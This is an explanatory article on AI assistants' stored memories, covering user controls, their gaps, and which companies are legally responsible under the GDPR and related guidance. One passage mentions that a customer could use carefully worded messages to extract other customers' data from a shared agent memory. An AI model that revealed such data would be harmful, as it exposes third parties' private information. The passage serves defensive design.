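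Turning off saved memories in Microsoft Copilot stops it from saving new ones but doesn't delete existing ones. Microsoft provides a separate button for that. Another setting controls whether Copilot exchanges information with Bing, Edge and MSN. Users can also choose whether Microsoft personalises the ads in Copilot, which may involve using their chat history and saved memories.

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate version, a user who objects to one wrong inference may have to give up all the others. To remove something completely, they must first delete the saved memory, then either switch off personalisation from chat history, which deletes every inference Copilot has made from earlier conversations, or contact their IT administrator.

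### What the displays leave out

All of these controls require the user to find the information, and the displays aren't complete. In July 2025, Joshi asked ChatGPT what it knew about her personal life, and its answer didn't fully match the saved memories listed in her settings (*We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, 2025). She suspected that ChatGPT had searched her past conversations to answer, while the list contained only a selection kept for the long term.

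OpenAI now acknowledges a similar gap, saying that the memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, that come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually, or that are "unsuitable for the summary". It doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. If the summary doesn't mention epilepsy, the woman in the example can't tell whether ChatGPT still stores her diagnosis.

A user can also check what ChatGPT used for a particular answer. "Sources" may appear below a personalised reply and link to the chat, note, file or email behind it. The user can then open the item, correct or delete a saved memory, or mark the source as irrelevant. This is probably the most practical way to find a bad note, because the user can trace an odd answer to something they can fix.

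However, OpenAI says that the sources may not include everything that shaped a reply, so an answer with no sources could still depend on something ChatGPT remembered. Gemini normally labels answers that use saved information, but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says the label sometimes appears by mistake. A user might then look for a saved note that had nothing to do with the answer.

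Asking the assistant what it remembers isn't a reliable check either. Ellis found that Gemini's answers about its memory were inconsistent and sometimes incomplete. After she typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats", Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it still remembered that she had changed something about cats in her memory summary.

That was one test by one journalist, and the information about cats was hardly sensitive. But if a user deletes a reference to her epilepsy, a record that she removed something about epilepsy reveals most of what she wanted to hide. It isn't clear where Gemini got the information about the deletion, though it might have been the history of changes that Google offers as a convenience.

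### The case for relying on users

Despite these gaps, Joshi, who works on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, makes a serious case for user control as the main safeguard. She calls memory a "governance surface", meaning a part of the system where people can influence how it behaves. Part of her case is that users know things OpenAI can't, such as whether they are still vegetarian, or whether they would mind a health problem coming up while they draft an email to their boss. They can therefore adjust the memory to suit their own tolerance for risk.

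People can also understand a list of memories, with notes such as "User has epilepsy", far better than a model's weights or its training data, which is too large for anyone to read. As Joshi puts it, users can "simply notice what their AI assistant remembers, and decide if that's okay".

After correcting a note, the user can ask a question to see whether the answer has changed. Joshi adds that providers have a commercial reason to cooperate, because people are more likely to use a personalised assistant that is useful to them.

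Providers have also improved since 2025, when she complained that users couldn't keep a health conversation from affecting a work email without turning memory off altogether. Claude now gives each project its own memory, and OpenAI offers project-only memory, which keeps a project's chats separate from all the others. Both still fall short of the rule she wanted, under which an assistant would remember health conversations only when she asked for health advice, but they let a careful user separate parts of their life.

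### Where user control falls short

Most people are not that careful, and the defaults apply to everyone who never opens the settings. In Dash and colleagues' sample, ChatGPT had created 96% of the saved memories without being asked. A right to delete memories helps only users who know the memories exist and take the time to delete them. Some of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees did not know they existed.

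The effort is considerable even for someone who does know. In Dash and colleagues' sample, people with saved memories had about 32 each. Reading 32 notes takes a few minutes, but deleting one properly can mean going through months of chats, as with the epilepsy diagnosis. Someone who uses three assistants has to do this separately for each, under different rules.

Zhang and colleagues' participants wanted to approve each memory before the system saves it. This would help with hidden notes but could soon become a nuisance. At the rate Dash and colleagues found, users would face a request about every eleven messages, and many would presumably start clicking yes without reading. Requests limited to special-category data would come up about once every 150 messages, which seems tolerable. Claude's notices about sensitive topics are fairly close to this, although they appear when it saves something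 rather than before.

Even an accurate memory that the user controls may not have the intended effect. Joshi repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask her reflective questions one at a time. Her saved memories included several versions of this instruction, but ChatGPT didn't reliably follow it. The test is more than a year old, and newer models may well do better.

Providers also decide which controls exist. Claude's chat assistant now shares its memory with Cowork, Anthropic's tool for handing over longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. Users have no setting to keep the two apart on one account while memory is on, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*. When Anthropic moved users to the new system, those who thought Claude had forgotten something could export their old memory and paste the missing part back in, but only until September 9, 2026.

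Finally, user controls don't protect people who aren't users. The father who can't take ibuprofen has no way to see or delete what his child's account stores about him, and neither does someone whose emails ChatGPT reads through another person's connected inbox. Their privacy depends on what the account holder chooses to delete.

Joshi accepts that user control "isn't a silver bullet" and needs careful design and outside oversight. User control works well for correcting mistakes that users notice, and it would be hard to replace there because often nobody else knows the note is wrong. It works much less well as the main protection for sensitive information. Claude's default of not saving health details protects people who have never heard of the setting, though people who would have liked it to remember have to repeat themselves sometimes. They can turn the setting on, which is far easier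 than tracking down a diagnosis after it has spread.

Regulators still ask users to do some of this work themselves. On October 27, 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, advised people to set "clear limits" for AI agents, avoid giving them permanent authorisations, and review their memory and history to protect personal data, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

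The warning about authorisations matters because a list of remembered facts doesn't cover what an agent can do. Gemini Agent, for example, can carry out tasks in a remote browser, and Google stores the cookies that keep it signed in to websites so that it can use them in future chats. Users can delete these cookies under the Remote Browser Data setting, and doing so signs them out of every site they visited through that browser. Clearing only the memory summary would apparently leave the agent signed in.

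## Who is legally responsible for the stored memory?

Someone who can't find or delete a memory in the settings can ask a company to do so. Under the EU's GDPR, the company that has to answer may not be the one whose servers hold the memory. Most duties fall on the controller, which must have a lawful reason for keeping personal data and must deal with requests from the people the data is about. A processor mainly has to follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure and help the controller meet its duties.

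A company can be both a controller and a processor, because it has a separate role for each way it uses the data. For example, a provider might be a processor for a customer's memory store and a controller for a copy of the same notes in its own logs.

### Purposes and essential means

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a controller is whoever "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. Organisations that decide these together are joint controllers under Article 26. They must agree who handles which duties, but a data subject can make a request to any of them. Under Article 28, a processor needs a contract with the controller and may act only on the controller's documented instructions.

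In its Guidelines 07/2020, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, separates essential from non-essential means of processing. Only a controller can decide the essential means: which personal data to process, about whom, for how long, and who may have access. A processor can decide non-essential means, such as which software to use and the details of security. Without this distinction, almost any cloud company would be a controller, because it chooses its own servers and software.

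A provider can choose the vector database and the encryption for a memory store without becoming a controller. Whoever decides that the store should hold notes about customers' health, or keep them for five years, is acting as a controller.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, applies a British version of the GDPR with nearly identical definitions. In August 2024, the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* similarly distinguished "overarching decisions", such as the types and sources of data, from day-to-day operational ones. The ICO looks at who has real influence over each activity, so a contract that calls the provider a processor is useful evidence but doesn't settle whether it is one.

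### A personal account

The provider is normally the controller of the memory in a personal account. OpenAI chose to give ChatGPT a memory and decided what it should extract from chats and how it should revise its notes. Anthropic decided that Claude should leave out health details unless the user opts in. Users can change some of this, but only by choosing among options the provider designed. The ICO likewise regards a developer that runs its own consumer chatbot as a controller for much of the processing.

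The user usually has no duties under the GDPR, even when they tell the assistant about other people, because Article 2's household exemption covers what individuals do in their purely personal or domestic life. For example, a ChatGPT user who mentions that their father can't take ibuprofen doesn't have to send him a privacy notice.

The father can take his request to OpenAI, although this exemption means his child has no obligations to him under the GDPR. A provider might argue that it keeps the note only on the user's behalf, as a processor, and that the user's exemption leaves the father with no controller to complain to. Recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, rules out most of this argument by confirming that the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities. The recital doesn't settle which of the two the provider is, but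 the test of purposes and essential means does, and here it points to a controller.

The EU's Court of Justice has read the household exemption narrowly. It refused to apply it to a woman who posted details about her fellow church volunteers on a public website (*Lindqvist*, 2003), or to a home security camera that also filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014). Private notes about a family dinner seem safely exempt, but a landlord who uses a personal account to keep track of tenants is probably a controller for those notes, alongside the provider. The AEPD left domestic use out of its 2026 guidance on agents, but noted that such use may still raise compliance questions.

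### An enterprise workspace

When an organisation buys a workspace for its staff, the organisation is normally the controller and the provider is its processor. The ICO gives the example of a law firm that uses a language model to summarise legal documents, some of which contain personal data. The firm is the controller because it decided why it wants the summaries and in what setting to produce them. The AEPD takes the same view of memory specifically, treating an outside service as a processor when it saves the context of a user's interactions as part of the customer's own processing. It also treats a company that supplies the whole agent as a service as a processor.

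Providers' standard data processing terms for business customers generally follow this split, with the customer as controller and the provider handling content on the customer's instructions. These terms tend to cover content as a whole and leave the details of memory to the product documentation, such as OpenAI's rule that it keeps stored conversations until the customer deletes them. Article 28 requires the contract to set out how long the processing lasts and what types of data and people it covers. OpenAI's rule leaves the duration to the customer, so an organisation that never sets a limit has in effect chosen to keep its employees' stored memories indefinitely.

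The EDPB accepts that a provider can be a processor, following the customer's instructions, even if it designed the product and wrote the contract. But the provider must give the customer a detailed description of the service, so that the customer can make the final decision to approve it. It also can't change the essential elements later without the customer's approval.

The second condition could matter a good deal for memory products, because they change often. If a provider switched a workspace from saved memories to automatic summaries without asking the customer, it would be deciding for itself which personal data to store.

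### An app built on a provider's memory

Suppose a company builds a language tutor on Anthropic's Managed Agents and has it remember each learner's mistakes. If the company sells the tutor directly to learners, the company is the controller, because it decided that the tutor should remember the mistakes and why. Anthropic is the company's processor.

If the company sells the tutor to schools instead, the school may be the controller, the tutor company its processor, and Anthropic a sub-processor, meaning a processor hired by another processor. Under Article 28, the school must authorise Anthropic's involvement, and the tutor company is liable to the school if Anthropic fails in its duties. If the tutor runs on Amazon Bedrock, the sub-processor might be Amazon. A parent who wants to know who holds a child's learning record need only ask the school, even though a sub-processor may hold it.

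Adding memory can also give a company a legal role it didn't have before. According to the AEPD, an agent may send non-personal text to an outside service, for instance to have it translated. The service has no role under data protection law if it can't link the text to a user, but it becomes a processor if it links the requests to a particular user to save the context of their interactions. A developer who switches on stored conversations may therefore need a data processing contract that the app didn't need before.

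An agent also deals with companies that act on their own behalf. In one of the AEPD's examples, an agent collects an employee's billing information from a car rental company that the employer uses. The employer and the rental company are separate controllers, as they would be if a member of staff had asked for the bill. The AEPD is more worried about an agent that accepts terms or gives consent while using a website, because this can create a new relationship between the site and the user. It wants controllers to prevent agents from giving consent automatically without some kind of control.

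### An employee's own account

A recruiter pastes candidates' CVs into a personal ChatGPT account and asks for a shortlist. ChatGPT saves to its memory that one candidate is returning to work after an illness, despite being trained not to save such details.

The household exemption doesn't apply, because recruiting is work. The recruiter is acting for the employer, which remains the controller for its hiring. The EDPB doesn't normally regard staff as separate controllers when they act within their organisation. However, the employer has no data processing contract for this account, and OpenAI runs the account as a consumer service, for which OpenAI is a controller. The candidate's details have therefore gone from one controller to another without an agreement between them.

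The employer still has to answer the candidate, but its administrators can't search the account, set a retention period or delete the note, and the recruiter keeps the note after leaving the company. The employer could argue that it had banned personal accounts. That would help more if it had also enforced the ban and offered staff a workspace, since the GDPR requires controllers to take suitable organisational measures. A recruiter who copied the CVs for their own purposes, such as starting a rival agency, would become a controller too.

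### When a processor becomes a controller

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the regulation by exceeding its instructions and determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing, though not for the whole workspace. It needs its own lawful basis for what it did, and will often lack one.

A provider is most clearly responsible as a controller when it uses stored memories for its own purposes, such as training. In the ICO's worked example, one company adapts and hosts a model for another as its processor. It can use what people type into that model to train later versions of its own only if the customer agrees to share the data, and each company is then a separate controller. Some companies told the ICO that they should remain processors even then, because customers benefit from better models. The ICO replied that it does "not accept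 this argument" in *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, which reports the outcome of the consultation.

Safety monitoring is harder to classify. The GDPR requires processors to secure the data they hold, so some logging is part of the service. But the AEPD lists security, along with retraining, among the purposes that may be unrelated to the original controller, though it accepts that such processing can be lawful. Anthropic's 30-day retention for its most capable models seems closer to a controller's decision, because Anthropic chose the purpose and the period, and a customer without a special arrangement can't instruct it to do otherwise. If so, a company could be the controller of its agents' memory files while Anthropic is the controller of the prompts the agents copied them into.

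The roles matter most when someone suffers harm. For example, an employee might ask a workspace assistant about her brother's drinking, and the assistant might record the problem as hers and later mention it in a report to her manager. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the employer is liable as controller for damage from processing that breaks the regulation. The provider is liable as processor only if it breached one of the GDPR's duties for processors or went against the employer's instructions. If the two are joint controllers, she can claim the full amount from either company, unless that company proves it was in no way responsible. The company that pays can then recover a share from the other.

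### Does choosing what to remember count?

The assistant itself selected the note about her brother. If a workspace assistant saves most of its notes unprompted, as ChatGPT did in Dash and colleagues' sample, a process designed by the provider selects those notes from thousands of remarks, without anyone at the customer choosing them. Because the choice of data is an essential means of processing, the provider is arguably at least a joint controller, regardless of its label in the contract.

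One of the ICO's examples supports this argument. A company hires a consultancy to study the emotional tone of the queries that people type into its app. If the company's instructions are high-level and the consultancy uses a lot of its own judgement, the consultancy could be a joint controller. The same reasoning could apply to an AI provider told to "remember whatever seems useful", because that instruction is also very high-level.

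The reply is that the customer made this decision by turning memory on. If it can also turn memory off, set a retention period and keep some projects separate, it has decided what kinds of data are stored and for how long. The EDPB's test concerns types of data, not individual items. Similarly, a company that buys a spam filter doesn't approve each message the filter blocks, but few people would call the filter's supplier a controller of the company's email.

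The AEPD's guidance also supports holding the customer responsible. It describes an agent's level of autonomy, from only making proposals to acting while a person watches, as the controller's design decision.

On balance the reply seems right, provided the customer knew what it was approving. The EDPB allows ready-made services, so a simple on/off switch can be enough, but the customer needs a detailed description of what the system will remember. OpenAI's statement that its memory summary may omit details "unsuitable for the summary" would be a weak basis for approval in a workspace. The reply is also wrong if the provider keeps summaries or embeddings after the customer's retention period ends, because the provider has then decided for itself how long to keep them.

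A customer that wants its provider to stay a processor should therefore set written limits on what kinds of data the assistant may remember, about whom and for how long, and on who can see the data. These limits become part of the customer's documented instructions. The customer's audit rights determine whether it can check that the provider follows them.

### How regulators differ

Spain's and Britain's regulators agree that an organisation can't blame its agent. They begin from different assumptions about the provider, though.

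The AEPD treats agents as means that a controller selects, and tells the controller to work out each outside company's role as it would if people did the task. The controller must also document these roles and where the data go. According to a fair summary in Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, an agent's technical autonomy doesn't change who is responsible. The blog adds that the Dutch regulator warned in February 2026 that organisations deploying highly autonomous agents remain fully accountable.

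The ICO, by contrast, doubts that the supplier of a closed model, whose workings customers can't inspect or fundamentally change, can usually claim to be only a processor. The developer has already chosen the training data, the architecture and the protections against risk, and these choices partly determine what happens to data when a customer uses the model. The ICO therefore thinks joint controllership is often more likely.

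Technology companies objected to the ICO's analysis. They accepted that they were controllers while developing a model, but most said that their customers decide how to use it. One company thought joint controllership created confusion and preferred clear contracts. A trade body feared that the stronger party would push duties onto the weaker one, and that requests from data subjects would take longer. The ICO kept its position, replying that joint controllers needn't share every duty equally and that no contract overrides the facts. Five of the seven people or organisations that used its survey form had agreed with its analysis, but seven is a very small number, and nine more had replied by email.

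The ICO's reasoning about models applies only partly to memory. A customer can't remove a fact from a model's weights but may well be able to read, correct and delete saved memories. The Spanish approach fits better when the customer can inspect the stored memory. The ICO's doubts still seem justified for derived memory that the customer can't see, because the ICO gives weight to how much information and control the developer provides.

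The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) allow both approaches. The Council is separate from the EU and has its own data protection treaty, Convention 108. Under the May 12 draft, a deployer may be responsible even if another company supplies the system, depending on the deployer's role and influence over the processing, and several parties may share responsibility. The draft classes profiling through memory as a system-level risk, meaning it depends on how people set up and use a product as well as on the model. It also notes that companies may use memory to develop their products, which is the kind of purpose that can make a provider a controller.

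British organisations are still waiting for more definite guidance. In a January 2026 report, the ICO said that organisations remain responsible for the agentic AI they develop, deploy or integrate, but named the division of roles along the supply chain as a new risk. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *ICO tech futures report agentic AI* (2026), notes that the problem may be worse where several vendors are involved. In the report's closing part, *Next steps*, the ICO warned readers not to treat the report as guidance. In May, it promised dedicated guidance on agents and a code of practice on AI.

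On October 8, the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents. "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," said the regulator's Richard Nevinson (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The answers will inform a statutory code, which the ICO would take into account when enforcing the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). One of the call's 30 requests is about what developers should tell deployers so that they can set out who is controller and who is processor (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published a week before the November 20 deadline, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

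## What does data protection law require of the stored memory?

The GDPR has no special rules for AI memory, so the controller of a memory store has to follow the same rules as the controller of a customer database. The GDPR's definition of personal data is broad enough to cover saved memories, summaries of old chats and log entries. The rules determine whether the controller may keep the information, for how long, and what duties it has to the people the information is about.

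### Why a store is easier to correct than a model

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else ChatGPT might say about him. The error came from the model's weights, where a date of birth can't be looked up.

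The same mistake in a memory store is much easier to fix. The provider can search the user's notes for the wrong birthday and correct it without changing the model, so the next prompt contains the right date. The AEPD expects organisations to design an agent's memory from the start so that people can exercise all their GDPR rights over it. It also suggests a catalogue of the contents that staff can search, and a record of who has looked at what. A provider that designed the store itself can hardly argue that a correction is technically impossible.

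Derived memories are harder to find by search. A search for "epilepsy" finds the note "The user has epilepsy" but misses "The user no longer drives and avoids flashing lights". To connect the second note to the diagnosis, the provider needs its provenance, a record of where it came from and when and how the system wrote it. Without that record, a person or another model has to reread the stored memories and guess which ones relate to the diagnosis. The Council of Europe's draft guidelines similarly warn that people may struggle to exercise their rights when language-model systems leave no accessible traces of what they did with the data.

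Embeddings are worse still, because software can recover the original text from them even though people can't read them. In 2023, Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of short passages word for word from their embeddings.

### Can a guess about someone be personal data?

The opinions and guesses that a memory system stores about a user can be that user's personal data, even if the provider generated them. The phrase "any information" in the GDPR's definition includes opinions and assessments, provided that they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in *Nowak* (2017), after Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers were personal data. The examiner's comments were too, because they concerned his performance and could affect his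 career.

The note "User likes Nirvana" easily passes the same test. It is about the user, the system keeps it to shape answers to that user, and it changes those answers. The note passes even though ChatGPT inferred it from a request for similar bands.

The GDPR covers only personal data. In *YS and Others* (2014), the Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. A general rule that an agent has learned, such as how to fill in a customs form, could fall outside the GDPR for a similar reason, but a summary of somebody's habits, worries and plans is almost certainly covered.

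In *Nowak*, the Court also said that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose for which the controller holds it. Wrong exam answers are accurate data because the script exists to record what the candidate knew on the day. A model's stored inference about a user exists to inform later chats, so the fair comparison is with the user's actual life. A provider could argue that a wrong inference is still accurate because the note correctly records what the model concluded, but the note isn't kept for that purpose.

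An inference can also be sensitive when the facts behind it are not. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A name isn't normally sensitive, but together with the official's name it can reveal sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data that could reveal this counted as processing special-category data, which Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies.

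Information can also count as health data when it is uncertain whom it concerns. In *Lindenapotheke*, a 2024 case about a German online pharmacy, the Court treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data even though the buyer might have ordered them for someone else. The note that wrongly says the user can't take ibuprofen would therefore probably count as health data, even though it is about the wrong person.

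It is less clear how far Article 9 covers remarks that only suggest sensitive information. Requests for kosher recipes suggest a religion, and late-night questions about insomnia suggest a health problem. If every remark that allowed such an inference counted as sensitive, Article 9 would apply to most of a memory store. A provider could reasonably argue that a recipe request reveals nothing until somebody draws the conclusion, but that defence fails once the system writes "User is Jewish" in a summary. The defence also weakens as models get better at making these inferences on the spot from harmless-looking notes.

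### Having a reason to keep it

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data. Three of them matter for a consumer assistant: the person's consent, a contract with that person, and the controller's legitimate interests. Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory in the EU and UK.

A provider might prefer to rely on its contract with the user as the legal basis, since users sign up for an assistant that remembers them. In its 2023 judgment on Meta and Germany's competition authority, however, the Court held that this basis covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and it doubted that personalised content was indispensable to a social network. ChatGPT and Claude both work with memory switched off, so the contract looks like a poor basis for the many notes that ChatGPT creates unprompted, though it may well cover a note that the user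 asked for.

That leaves legitimate interests as the legal basis for much of the automatic memory. The controller has to identify a specific interest, show that it needs the data for that interest, and check that the person's interests don't outweigh it. A note that someone is vegetarian probably passes this test. A psychological profile that the user can't see is much harder to justify, because few people expect one when they ask for help with a spreadsheet.

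Storing special-category data requires more than legitimate interests, and providers usually need explicit consent. Someone who types "remember that I have epilepsy" has arguably given it for that note, if they understood what would happen to the note. Claude's separate switch for sensitive topics also comes close to what Article 9 requires. But ChatGPT seems to have saved some sensitive notes that users didn't ask it to save. OpenAI would need separate explicit consent for these, and a general setting that was on by default is unlikely to qualify.

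### Purpose, amount and time

Article 5 of the GDPR requires controllers to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. "To improve your experience" is too vague, and the EU's data protection authorities gave nearly the same phrase as an example of a bad purpose in 2013. "To tailor answers in your own chats" is better because it is specific enough to tell when a further use needs its own justification. For example, a user's wish for better dinner suggestions does not by itself justify using the stored memory to choose advertisements.

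Purpose limitation doesn't obviously prevent the cross-domain leakage that PersistBench measures. If the stated purpose is to personalise every answer, using a note about someone's schooling in an answer about their health fits that purpose, even if the note distorts the answer. The distortion is more of an accuracy or fairness problem. A controller that defines narrower purposes, such as using health notes only for health questions, would breach its own stated purposes if it mixed the two domains.

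Minimisation means keeping only the data necessary for the purpose. This fits poorly with a process that reads every chat and saves whatever might be useful later. The AEPD discusses a customer service agent that keeps past complaints in long-term memory to handle new ones better. The company has to consider whether the agent needs the customers' personal data for that. Often it wouldn't, because the note "A full reset fixed the router" is just as useful to the next customer without Ms García's name and address.

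The GDPR sets no maximum storage period. Controllers must delete or anonymise personal data once they no longer need it, and must tell people how long they will keep it or how they decide this. An assistant has some reason to remember the dry cough in Zaman and Hoque's data for a few weeks, but very little reason after two years. A single expiry date short enough for the cough would also delete an allergy that still matters, so the AEPD's advice to set different periods for different categories makes sense. The agency also suggests automatic clean-ups that remove stale entries, contradictions and leftover passwords.

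Finally, personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, even if nobody has complained. A provider can't realistically be expected to keep perfect notes, but it could compare each new note with what the user wrote, as Dash and colleagues did, and reject any that don't match.

### Dividing a memory by purpose, case and user

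The AEPD turns these principles into a design for organisations that use agents. It sorts memory into four kinds:

| Kind of memory | Who or what it serves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation-wide | Every task | The company's policy on refunds |
| Per purpose | One kind of processing | How to book staff travel |
| Per case | One matter or client | What a customer said in one complaint |
| Per user | One member of staff, within a given purpose | That an employee prefers short summaries |

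The AEPD made this division, though the examples are illustrative. It accepts arrangements that fall between a single repository and full separation. The boundaries can be physical, logical or set by how the agent searches a catalogue.

If a customer service agent keeps all complaints in one memory, a customer could use carefully worded messages to extract details about other customers or the staff who handled their cases, even if the agent has been instructed not to reveal them. With a separate memory for each case, the agent would have no details about other customers to reveal.

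The AEPD also wants to keep an employee's preferences out of decisions that should follow company policy. If an agent has learned that a manager likes to reject refund requests quickly, it could reasonably adjust the length of its summaries, but that preference shouldn't affect whether a customer gets a refund. The AEPD suggests that the agent ignore user memory for some actions, such as final decisions or access to certain tools.

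Some tasks may need no lasting memory, and for these the AEPD suggests letting users switch it off or turning it off by default. The AEPD notes that telling an agent to disregard stored data is different, because the data remain. For a model that serves several purposes, it recommends that the model's own logs record only the origin and type of each request. The contents can then go into a separate log for each purpose.

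When memory is strictly divided, the system can't link two complaints that have the same cause, and new staff get none of their colleagues' useful context. The guidance leaves that trade-off to the controller, which seems right, because a dental practice has more reason to accept these drawbacks than a company that sells garden furniture.

Under the Council of Europe's draft guidelines, organisations should identify, assess, mitigate and monitor the risks of a language-model system over its whole life. Completing an assessment doesn't make the processing lawful. The organisation may conclude that no added safeguard would be enough, and that it should redesign the system or not start the processing. For memory, that could mean leaving out a feature that builds psychological profiles, even if the profiles would be very well secured.

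The guidelines supplement Convention 108 without changing it. It isn't clear whether the responsible committee adopted them at its plenary in November 2026, so the May version is best treated as a draft.

### Asking for the memory, and having it changed

A data subject can use Article 15 to ask whether a controller holds data about them and to get a copy. They can also find out why the controller uses the data, who receives it, how long the controller plans to keep it and, if it came from someone else, any available information about the source. The controller normally has a month to answer, with two more for complex requests, and can't usually charge. In a 2023 Austrian case, the Court of Justice held that the copy must be a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of the data.

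The right of access covers more than the memory page in an assistant's settings. OpenAI may leave a detail out of the summary because it is unsuitable there, but that doesn't justify omitting it from the answer to an access request. A list of embedding values would be accurate but unintelligible, so the controller should supply the text they represent. Zaman and Hoque reported that ChatGPT's exported file no longer seems to include memory entries. A company can provide more in response to a formal request than in the export, but if it kept the memories and left them out of both, its response would be incomplete. The controller may withhold some material to protect other people's rights or trade secrets.

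The woman with epilepsy could also make a single request for erasure under Article 17 instead of hunting through her chats, notes and files. She can withdraw any consent she gave, after which OpenAI would need another legal basis to keep the diagnosis. She also has a ground for erasure if OpenAI never had a valid basis. The request concerns data about her wherever they are, so it should cover the saved memory, the summary, the embeddings and the neurologist's letter, even if she doesn't know they exist. The right has exceptions, for instance where the company needs the data for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep them.

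Rectification under Article 16 can create a record about someone else. If the user tells OpenAI that the ibuprofen note is wrong, the company could delete it or change "the user" to "the user's father". The changed note would be accurate and may be useful to the family, but it would also be a health record about a man who never asked for one. Article 18 lets the user demand that the company stop using a disputed note while it checks whether the note is accurate.

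The right to object in Article 21 applies when the controller relies on legitimate interests or a public task. The person gives reasons from their own situation, and the controller must stop processing the data unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh them. A provider is unlikely to have such grounds for remembering a user's taste in music. The GDPR also includes a right to data portability, which is more useful for moving memories elsewhere than for deleting them.

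After a correction or deletion, Article 19 requires the controller to inform everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An assistant that put an old diagnosis into a web search or an email has sent it outside the memory store. Without a record of where each note went, the company can't easily tell whom to inform.

### People in someone else's chats

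The father who can't take ibuprofen has nearly all the same rights, although he has never used ChatGPT. He can ask OpenAI, as the controller, what data it holds about him, have it corrected, object to its use and demand its erasure.

In theory, he should also hear about the note without asking. When a controller gets personal data from someone other than the data subject, Article 14 requires it to tell that person within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. OpenAI may know him only as "the user's father". To notify him, it would first have to collect more data about him, including his name and address. If the exemption applied, OpenAI could instead take other measures, such as publishing a notice, and the father would have to come across a privacy policy and realise that it applied to him.

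An access request doesn't help much either, because a provider organises memory by account and the note contains no name. If he gives his child's details, the company might find the note, but its answer would confirm that the child has an account and repeat something the child said in private. Article 15 protects other people's rights as well as his. A tool that searched every user's memory for mentions of a particular person could find the note, but it would be a much greater threat to privacy than the note itself.

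This is easier in an organisation. If an employee's assistant has stored the fact that a supplier is getting divorced, the supplier can ask the employer, which knows who he is and may be able to search the whole workspace. The AEPD warns that an agent's logs can hold data about people unconnected to the task, because the agent collects information from many sources. The employer has to be able to find that data too.

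Sensitive information about third parties is a bigger legal problem than missing notices. Explicit consent must come from the person the information is about, so a user cannot give it for someone else by saying "remember this" or using Claude's switch for sensitive topics. Few of the other exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR would suit a consumer product.

A provider could argue that it can't vet everything people say about their families, just as a search engine can't check every page in advance. The Court of Justice accepted that limit for search engines in *GC and Others* (2019). It held that they must comply with the ban on processing sensitive data, but by reviewing a page after somebody complains. The provider's argument became weaker in December 2025, when the Court held in *Russmedia* that the operator of an advertising site must look for sensitive data before it publishes an advertisement.

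A private note is less harmful than a public advertisement, and no court appears to have chosen between these precedents for AI memory. But the provider's case is weaker than a search engine's, because a memory system selects each note and writes it in its own words, so it can leave out the father's health. Claude already leaves out the user's own health by default.

### The changes under negotiation

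The EU may soon give AI memory a firmer legal basis. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. Its proposed Article 88c covers the development and operation of AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, according to a February 2026 note by the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet. Although most of the debate has been about training, the article would probably also apply to memory, because writing and reading notes about users is part of an assistant's operation.

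The governments' April draft rejected the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the negotiating position they agreed on October 21, 2026 restores the idea as Article 88bis. The Council of the EU announced that position in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the Council's text would let companies process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Safeguards and the right to object would apply whatever legal basis a company chose. This could help users, who today can't object under Article 21 when a provider relies on a contract. The exception for sensitive data covers only data that end up in training material incidentally, and a company that finds such data has to delete them or, if it can't, keep them out of the model's output. The exception wouldn't seem to cover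 an assistant that saves a diagnosis on purpose.

Two other changes could affect memory. Data with the names replaced by codes would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone from them, but this wouldn't exempt processors, so a provider that hosts a customer's memory store would still be subject to the GDPR. Companies would also find it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, though how much easier is not yet clear. The Commission's original draft allowed refusals when people used their right of access for purposes other than protecting their data, and a broad version of that rule might have prevented Dash and colleagues' study, which relied on access requests.

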